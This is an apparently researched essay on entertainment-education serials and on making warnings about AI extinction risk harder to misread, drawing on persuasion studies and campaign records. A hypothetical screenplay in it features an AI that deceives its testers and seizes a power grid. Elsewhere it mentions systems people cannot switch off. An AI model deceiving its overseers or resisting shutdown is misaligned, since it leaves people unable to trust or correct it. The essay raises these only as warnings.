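Each kind of character meets consequences that viewers can see. The Communication Initiative's *Sabido Methodology* traces this to the psychologist Albert Bandura, who argued that people learn by watching others and are more likely to copy what they see rewarded. In a 1965 experiment, Bandura showed children a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Children who saw the adult punished copied the attack less often, but when Bandura offered a reward for copying it, they did about as well as the other children. Punishing a villain may therefore discourage viewers from imitating him, but they may still remember how he did it.

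The transitional character matters most for a warning because undecided viewers are supposed to identify with that character. Mike in *Don't Be a Sucker* was an early example, but he failed because viewers despised him for changing his mind twice in a few minutes. Sabido's characters had months to change their minds, as his first educational serial, *Ven Conmigo*, ran for 280 half-hour episodes.

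Later producers often added a spoken epilogue, in which a respected actor steps out of the story to comment on it. In *Jasoos Vijay*, an Indian detective serial about HIV, the film star Om Puri summed up the plot and asked viewers to write in with answers to a question. Producers also test ideas and scripts on audience members before broadcast. Singhal and Rogers (2004), in *The Status of Entertainment-Education Worldwide*, put the cost of all research at about 10% of a typical budget. Each annual campaign of the South African series *Soul City* took 18 months to prepare.

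The Mexican results are large, but they come from Televisa's own research institute and have no comparison group. While *Ven Conmigo* was on the air, 839,943 people enrolled in adult literacy classes, more than nine times as many as in the year before. The family planning serial *Acompáñame* coincided with a 33% rise in visits to government clinics. The government was promoting adult education and family planning at the same time, and Sabido says his model needs such services to be in place.

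### *Hum Log* and the Archie Bunker effect

India was the first country to borrow the method. *Hum Log* ("We People") followed a lower-middle-class family through 156 episodes in 1984 and 1985, and about 50 million people watched a typical episode. Its early ratings were poor. According to *Hum Log Story From Concept to After-Effects* (Singhal and Rogers, 1991), viewers complained of sermons about family planning, so after 13 episodes the makers toned down that theme and gave more time to the status of women and family harmony. They also added a popular subplot about gangsters and corrupt politicians, which distracted from the serial's purpose.

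The mother of the family, Bhagwanti, was meant as a bad example. She puts everyone else first, and her husband and mother-in-law mistreat her. The producers expected viewers to conclude from her suffering that women should have equal rights. Many viewers admired her instead, and men wrote in to say that India needed more women like her. Researchers call it the Archie Bunker effect when some of the audience identifies with a negative role model.

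Estimates of the effect's size differ widely. Brown and Singhal, in *Ethical Considerations of Promoting Messages Through the Popular Media*, write that 80% of the women who watched chose Bhagwanti as a positive role model. Singhal and Rogers mention only "some women viewers" and add that the effect usually involves a very small percentage of an audience. Perhaps women made up 80% of the people who chose Bhagwanti, and this was misreported as 80% of women viewers, but neither work gives the counts behind its claim.

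*Pro-Social Observational Learning from Television Soap Opera Models* (Singhal, 1988) reports a survey of 1,170 adults in and around Delhi, Pune and Madras. Interviewers asked whether people had learned good behaviour from each of ten characters. A woman could say yes about Bhagwanti because she admired the character's patience, or because she had resolved never to live like her, so the answers don't settle whether viewers sided with the wrong character.

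Bhagwanti's admirers could see that she suffered, but if they already thought a good wife should sacrifice herself, they took her suffering as a sign of her goodness. Brown and Singhal describe an even starker case, in which a missionary told the story of Jesus to the Sawi people of New Guinea and they took Judas for the hero, because they prized the skilful betrayal of a friend. A writer who uses a character's fate to condemn that character is assuming that the audience shares the writer's values.

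Bad consequences can also undermine a story's good examples. *Effects of a Prosocial Television Soap Opera in Promoting Women's Status* (Brown, 1991) found that the women in *Hum Log* did not consistently promote women's status, because their behaviour sometimes turned out badly for them. Those outcomes may be realistic, but a viewer could reasonably take them as advice to keep quiet.

The much-loved film actor Ashok Kumar delivered an epilogue after every episode of *Hum Log*, but viewers still admired Bhagwanti. Epilogues may be better at prompting people to act than at changing which characters they admire. After an episode in which a police inspector loses his sight while trying to save a child, Kumar asked viewers to become eye donors. About 200,000 people signed donation cards within two weeks, according to Brown and Singhal (1999) in *Entertainment-Education Media Strategies for Social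 Change*. Organ donation was extremely rare in India, so the broadcast probably caused many of these pledges, though nobody can separate the effect of Kumar's request from that of the story before it.

People who watched more of *Hum Log* held somewhat more favourable views of women's freedom and equality, the serial's main aims. Singhal and Rogers call these effects "all quite small", and viewers who already held such views may have watched more.

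### Trials in Tanzania and Nigeria

The Tanzanian radio serial *Twende na Wakati* ("Let's Go with the Times") provides better evidence, because one region received it later than the others. The serial promoted family planning and HIV prevention. Its negative model, a truck driver called Mkwaju, has girlfriends along his route and eventually dies of AIDS, while his wife, Tunu, gradually learns to stand up for herself. From 1993 to 1995, seven of Radio Tanzania's stations broadcast the serial, while the station serving the Dodoma region played something else. Everett Rogers and his colleagues surveyed about 2,750 households a year in both areas and questioned new clients at 79 clinics.

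In the first two years, the share of married women using family planning rose by about 10 percentage points where the serial was on the air, but not in Dodoma. It rose in Dodoma too once the station there began to broadcast the serial. Singhal and Rogers also credit the serial with persuading several hundred thousand adults to protect themselves against HIV. The delayed rise in Dodoma makes coincidence less likely, but the comparison still relied on a single region that was not chosen at random. It also raised an ethical problem, since the broadcasts might have prevented some unwanted pregnancies there.

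The economists Abhijit Banerjee, Eliana La Ferrara and Victor Orozco ran a trial in south-west Nigeria of *MTV Shuga*, a television drama about young people, sex and HIV. About 5,000 people aged 18 to 25 attended screenings in 80 places, which were randomly assigned to show either *Shuga* or a drama with no educational aim. Eight months later, *Shuga* viewers were twice as likely to get tested for HIV, and the women among them had fewer sexually transmitted infections.

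Because the comparison group also watched a drama, the trial shows that something about *Shuga* in particular changed behaviour, but not whether it was the characters, their fates or the facts about HIV. The economists separately tested two features, showing some audiences extra material about what other young people thought and having some people watch with friends. Neither made a significant difference. People who were more involved in the story changed more, but they may have differed from the others before watching.

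### A test of the transitional character

Igartua, González-Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Story-Driven Insights*, isolated the feature that Sabido's method depends on most. They first measured 927 people's prejudice on a scale from 1 to 7, then randomly assigned them to watch a short video that challenged one of three rumours about immigrants, such as that they increase crime. The protagonist supported immigrants throughout, came to support them, or expressed no attitude. The table shows estimates of how strongly viewers at three levels of prejudice identified with each protagonist.

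| Viewer's prejudice | No stated attitude | Transitional | Positive throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (2.28) | 3.73 | 3.78 | 4.01 |
| Middle (4.00) | 3.65 | 3.41 | 3.59 |
| High (5.42) | 3.58 | 3.10 | 3.24 |

The transitional character did worst with the prejudiced viewers it is meant to win over. Perhaps they saw a character who gave up that prejudice as a traitor or a weakling, though the researchers did not test why. Viewers who identified less with the character also felt less warmly towards immigrants, but the experiment did not set how strongly they identified, so one need not have caused the other.

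This is a serious problem for short films, but it may not apply to long serials. The Communication Initiative summarises a report claiming that serials that show gradual change are less likely to provoke a backlash. The claim comes from advocates of the method, but it is plausible and has a little evidence for part of it. Drexel University's *Must-See-TV* describes a study of another Indian serial in which watching one or two episodes made no difference to what people thought was normal in their community, but longer viewing was associated with a difference. Loyal viewers may have been more receptive from the start. To find out whether time helps, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to see the same change of heart happen in ten minutes or over ten weeks.

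### Rewriting a story about an AI founder

A screenwriter might want to warn about companies that race to build an AI they cannot control. In the first draft, the founder, Conrad Pell, is witty, rich and usually right. He skips the safety tests to beat a rival, his AI seizes the power grid, and he dies heroically trying to shut it down while his timid colleagues look on. An ambitious viewer could understand the warning and still want to be Pell.

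The writer could start by making Pell's fault plain. In a new early scene, he would read a report that the AI has deceived its testers, understand it, and delete it. Viewers could then no longer think of him as an unlucky visionary.

Next, the writer could give some of Pell's charm to the colleague who wants to delay the launch. That colleague is now Ruth, a hardware engineer who is funnier than Pell and beats him in arguments. The character who is right doesn't have to be dull. In *Don't Be a Sucker*, the character viewers liked best was a teacher who mocked the Nazis to their faces.

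The transitional character is Ben, a young programmer who worships Pell. He needs good reasons for joining the company and more than one scene in which to change his mind, or viewers may despise him as they despised Mike. A six-part series would suit him better than a film.

The new ending also has to leave out Pell's death, because viewers may see it as a sacrifice, much as they saw Bhagwanti's suffering. Instead, hospitals lose power, patients die, and Pell spends his days with lawyers while former friends avoid him. Ruth and Ben take the deleted report to the government, which stops the next launch. If they lost their careers and achieved nothing, the series would teach engineers to stay silent.

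Finally, the actress who plays Ruth speaks to the camera. She says which events were invented and explains that the real concern is a system that pursues the wrong goal, not one that hates people.

The writer should then show both versions to ordinary viewers and to people who might start such a company, and ask whom they would most like to be and what they think the writer wanted them to conclude. Pell may still be the favourite.

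Comparing the two versions would not show which of the five changes helped, but with a short story it is practical to test every combination. Making or omitting each change gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 versions. With 50 readers per version, or 1,600 in all, researchers can judge each change by comparing the 800 readers who got it with the 800 who did not. That is enough for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.14 standard deviations.

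### What the changes cost

The revised story is safer, but it may also be worse. Much of the pleasure of satire comes from working out what the satirist means, and a closing speech takes that away. Viewers who feel lectured can switch off, as the makers of *Hum Log* discovered. A novelist may also not want to tell readers what to think, and a book that leaves them unsure about Pell might stay with them longer.

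Making Pell an obvious villain could also weaken the warning. The people who persuade others to take terrible risks are often likeable, and viewers taught to watch for a man who deletes reports may not recognise the danger in one who is sincere and kind. Cooper and Schneider suspected that wartime propaganda about the Nazis had a similar effect. It is probably better to keep Pell attractive and make his decisions look bad.

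The evidence from health drama may not carry over to AI. *MTV Shuga* promoted a test that many viewers could get nearby, and the researchers could check whether they had taken it. Hardly anyone who watches a series about AI can cancel a launch. Most viewers could at best vote differently or support a law, and it would be hard to trace either to the series.

Sabido writes that the hardest part of his work over 50 years has been finding a moral framework that everyone involved accepts. This was easy for adult education, which nobody opposed, but much harder for family planning. It may be harder still for AI, because even people who fear AI disagree about what a good engineer should do. Some would choose as their heroine a researcher who resigns, while others would choose one who stays to make the system safer.

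## What makes an expert's warning harder to misread?

An expert can probably make a warning harder to misread by saying outright what listeners should conclude and do, and by answering their most likely objection. Dozens of experiments support both, but the gains are small, and the experiments measured persuasion rather than what people thought the message meant. Fairly good evidence also supports including a remedy, and weaker evidence supports speaking against one's own interest and choosing a trusted messenger. Hardly anyone has tested these features separately in warnings about AI.

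### Stating the conclusion

A speaker may leave the conclusion unstated to avoid sounding pushy, or hoping that people will be more convinced by a conclusion they reach themselves. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, summarises his meta-analyses of experiments that compared two versions of the same message.

| Change to the message | Studies | Average effect (correlation) |
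|---|---|---|
| State the overall conclusion | 17 | +0.10 |
| Make the conclusion more specific | 18 | +0.10 |
| Spell out the supporting argument | 18 | +0.14 |
| Name the sources of the evidence | 13 | +0.07 |
| Raise objections and answer them | 42 | +0.08 |
| Raise objections without answering them | 65 | −0.05 |

A correlation of 0.10 means that a random person who got the explicit version has about a 56% chance of ending up closer to the speaker's view than one who got the other version. O'Keefe found no sign that the benefit depended on people's education or whether they already agreed.

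Advertising is an exception. *Variations of Standpoint Explicitness In Advertising* (2010) cites a meta-analysis that found no benefit from stating an advertisement's conclusion, presumably because everyone knows that the conclusion is to buy the product. This may be a problem for the head of an AI company who describes a danger without saying what should follow from it, because listeners who take the warning for an advertisement can assume that the conclusion is to buy the company's product.

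These averages also don't reliably predict how well any single message will work. Across 30 such design choices and 1,149 studies, the typical effect is about 0.10, and for 28 of the 30 choices, the next study could plausibly find the opposite effect.

No published experiment seems to have compared an AI warning that states its conclusion with one that leaves it unstated. The nearest evidence comes from Engagious's focus groups, where conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy.

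### Answering the main objection

A two-sided message mentions the case against the speaker's view. Mike Allen's 1991 meta-analysis found that such messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones only if they answered that case, and O'Keefe's larger meta-analysis found the same. A speaker who raises an objection without answering it gives listeners a reason to disagree.

The objection that matters most for reversed readings is that warnings about AI are advertising by AI companies. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez describes how she answers it for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. She calls it a fair concern, then points out that scientists such as Yoshua Bengio give the same warning and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak publicly. She also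 suggests explaining early on that an AI need not be conscious or evil to deceive people. Rethink Priorities found a similar belief among Americans who rejected the 2023 statement on extinction, 5% of whom thought AI could not do harm because it was not sentient, sophisticated or autonomous.

Nobody has shown that these answers work. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal test of arguments about AI risk with and without counterarguments, in which people's opinions changed little. Kestin and Soares surveyed a talk at Harvard that included counterarguments, but they had no one-sided talk to compare it with.

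### Including a remedy

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why frightening messages sometimes fail. In this model, a listener first judges the threat. If it seems mild or unlikely to affect her, she ignores the message. If it frightens her, she considers whether the remedy works and whether she can carry it out. If the remedy seems good enough, she tries to control the danger by following the advice. Otherwise she tries to control her fear, for example by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is manipulating her.

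The model would explain why some frightened people call a warning hype, although people may also do so because they have good reasons to distrust the speaker. Lucy Popova reviewed the research in 2012 and found that some of the model's 12 propositions had not been tested and that tests of the others had given inconsistent results. In the later meta-analyses of fear appeals, showing people that a remedy works helped more clearly than reassuring them that they could carry it out.

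Most people cannot do anything about AI on their own, so the remedy is usually a law, and listeners have to believe that the law would work. Some liberals in the Engagious groups doubted it, and one asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. García Martínez met politicians who thought that a country unable to keep videos of suicides off the internet could hardly control AI. She replied that this was a reason to act before companies release the technology. That is an argument for acting soon, but it doesn't show that the law would work.

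A warning without a remedy also leaves listeners free to choose their own, as OpenAI's founders did when they decided to build AI first. ControlAI's campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, gives readers less room to choose their own because the sentence directly under its headline about extinction proposes prohibiting superintelligence. Researchers could test the page with and without that sentence.

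### Choosing who gives the warning

People may believe a distrusted speaker who argues against his own interest. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal persuaded hardly anyone that prosecutors should have less power. When he argued that they should have more, he was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor. Adam Berinsky similarly found that a Republican was especially effective at correcting a false rumour about the Democrats' health care reform. These results are suggestive, but researchers have run far fewer experiments on this effect than on explicit conclusions or two-sided messages.

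The technique fails if listeners disagree about what the speaker's interest is. An AI executive who warns about extinction may think he is hurting his company, while a suspicious listener thinks he is raising its value. A resignation is clearer, for the reasons given in the discussion of costly signals. Jacob Coxon's resignation got a quick response in Washington, where a House Democrat wanted to "act with urgency" three days later (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). But nobody has randomly assigned people to hear the same AI warning from either someone who resigned or someone who stayed.

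There is more research on whether a speaker the audience trusts helps. According to *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel), most theories of persuasion predict that credibility matters more to listeners who can't or don't want to think hard about the argument. That describes most people who hear a technical argument about AI. But the advantage may not last. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín) analysed studies in which people discounted a message because of its source and were more persuaded later. This happened when the arguments and the reason for distrust both made a strong first impression, and the effect was stronger when people learned about the source after the message. A warning from an AI executive could therefore gain force as people forget who gave it.

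There is little evidence on AI. In an online experiment on AI's energy use, Abel Brodeur found that messages from a scientist and a journalist differed very little in their effect, while negative messages increased support for regulation. Participants may have found both messengers equally trustworthy, so the result does not show that a chief executive would be as effective.

ControlAI pays video creators to carry its message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the group's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. These figures show how many people a popular messenger can reach, but not whether viewers believed the message or knew what ControlAI was asking them to do.

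### Message tests by campaigners

Campaigners have mostly tested which subject to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and colleagues at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations found that messages about extinction did worst. Within the two most successful themes, jobs and children, messages that described the risk did better than those that appealed to consensus.

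A British trial comes closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) reports that Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran the preregistered randomised trial in March 2026 with 3,467 adults who read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index seems to rank the harms against one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that extinction motivated people only a seventh as much as environmental harm.

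By the end, more than a quarter had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The lab had applied for $52,750 for its AI research on a crowdfunding site, and Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent funders. This climate funding is relevant when environmental harms come first, although preregistration makes it harder for researchers to choose their analysis after seeing the results.

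Tests that ask people which message they prefer can mislead. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes research in which people said gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them. But when the researchers tested advertisements on 350,000 people, urgent instructions combined with pictures of climate damage got the strongest response.

Asking people whether a message changed their minds is also risky. In a pilot study by the AI safety advocate Noah Wilson, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned after a three-minute article about superintelligence. Some may have said so to be agreeable, and the study had no comparison group. None of these tests reports how many people read the warning backwards.

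### Briefing legislators

ControlAI has the best-documented record of warning legislators in person. García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, usually with a colleague. She found that if she simply said AI posed an extinction risk, they were likely to ask how, and she lacked the authority to convince them. She had more success when she read out the 2023 statement and showed them the list of signatories. Because politicians politely hide disagreement, she judged a meeting by whether they acted afterward. One in three publicly backed the campaign.

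By 5 May 2026, ControlAI's campaign had 125 supporters from the British parliament and devolved legislatures. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reports that about 48.5% of those who met ControlAI and had not already signed went on to sign. Two members of a group that works with ControlAI wrote the post, and they declare the conflict of interest. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) appeals for donors but does not name the existing ones.

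Almost half is an impressive success rate for such an alarming message, but there was no comparison group, and politicians who accept a meeting may be more open to the idea than most. The statement they sign can also be read in more than one way. It contains a report that experts have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, a claim that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and a request that the government keep its promise of binding regulation. A politician who wants regulation but doubts the extinction claim could sign it honestly.

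Signatures also don't change the law on their own. In March 2026 MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but Parliament had not considered it when lgonza posted. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that by September legislators in both Britain and the United States had bills to ban the technology. ControlAI campaigns in both countries, but this does not show that its briefings caused the bills.

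### How to pretest a warning

Before publishing a warning, a campaigner can look for reversed readings by showing it to people who are likely to disagree with it, such as AI enthusiasts and people who distrust technology companies, and to some of the engineers or investors whose reaction could matter most. Thirty people from each group are enough to start. If 10% of a group would reverse the warning, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 will.

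They should see it as they would in real life, with the speaker's name and job, and then answer in their own words:

- What does the speaker want to happen?
- Who is supposed to do it?
- Who would gain if they did?

The interviewer shouldn't ask whether the warning sounds like marketing, because the question could suggest the answer, as may have happened in Cooper and Schneider's questionnaire about *Don't Be a Sucker*.

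Two people who do not know which version each participant saw should then sort the answers. "He wants investors to know how powerful his product is" is a reversed reading. "He wants regulation, which will hurt his smaller rivals" comes from someone who understood the request but suspects the motive. "He wants Congress to stop this, and he's wrong" is a plain rejection. The campaigner can then rewrite the warning and test it on new people. About 200 people need to see each version to show reliably that a rewrite has cut reversed readings from 20% to 10%.

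The campaigner should measure attitudes only after that, by randomly assigning new people to the old version, the new version or an unrelated text and asking what they think of the danger and the proposed remedy. The people must be new because answering questions about a message makes people think harder about it, as probably happened with the men interviewed about Mr Biggott. Detecting an effect the size of O'Keefe's 0.10 requires about 390 people in each group. A second survey a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

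### Rewriting "AI could kill us all"

Some speakers already state most of these points. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said he had resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence in it and partly to speak more freely. He explained how companies plan to automate AI research and gave a 50% chance that they would succeed by the end of 2028.

The warning "AI could kill us all" has none of this detail. The version below is an untested illustration with an invented speaker and invented odds.

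> I think there is about a 1 in 10 chance that AI will kill nearly everyone in the next 20 years. Companies are trying to build systems far more capable than people, and nobody knows how to make sure such systems do what we want or let us switch them off. Some experts think the chance is more like 1 in 1,000, but nobody would board a plane with those odds. I used to work for an AI company and still own shares in it, so I will probably lose money if you listen to me. I am asking Congress to stop every company, including my old one, from training more powerful systems until independent inspectors confirm that people can shut them down.

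The original sentence doesn't specify the kind of AI or how it would kill anyone, so listeners may think of robot soldiers or terrorists with chatbots. The new version describes a system that people cannot control, which makes both readings less likely. It also gives a reason for the fear, and spelling out the argument had the largest average effect in O'Keefe's table.

"Could" may mean a 1% chance to one listener and 50% to another, so the speaker gives a number. She also mentions experts who disagree, and answers the objection this raises with the comparison with a plane.

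The expert mentions her shares so that listeners are less likely to mistake the warning for a sales pitch. This could backfire, because she is also telling them that she wants to change their minds. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, explain that people who expect a persuasive message may resist it to protect their views, or move towards it in advance to avoid looking gullible. A pretest would show which response is more common here.

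The last sentence names who should act and what they should do. "Every company" is meant to block the exception that Sam Altman made for his own laboratory, though he might have made it anyway. The off switch is popular. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 86% of likely voters wanted one guaranteed for the most powerful systems. The halt in training may be less popular. Vaguer wording might win more agreement, but listeners would not all be agreeing to the same thing.

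The new version is more than 20 times as long as the old one, and a journalist may quote only its first sentence. So the speaker also needs a short version, such as "AI companies are trying to build machines that nobody knows how to control, and Congress should stop them until somebody does." The short version leaves out the odds and her shares, but still makes clear who should do what.

A critic who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million can understand every word of either version and still tell Congress to do nothing. The expert would need better evidence to change his mind.
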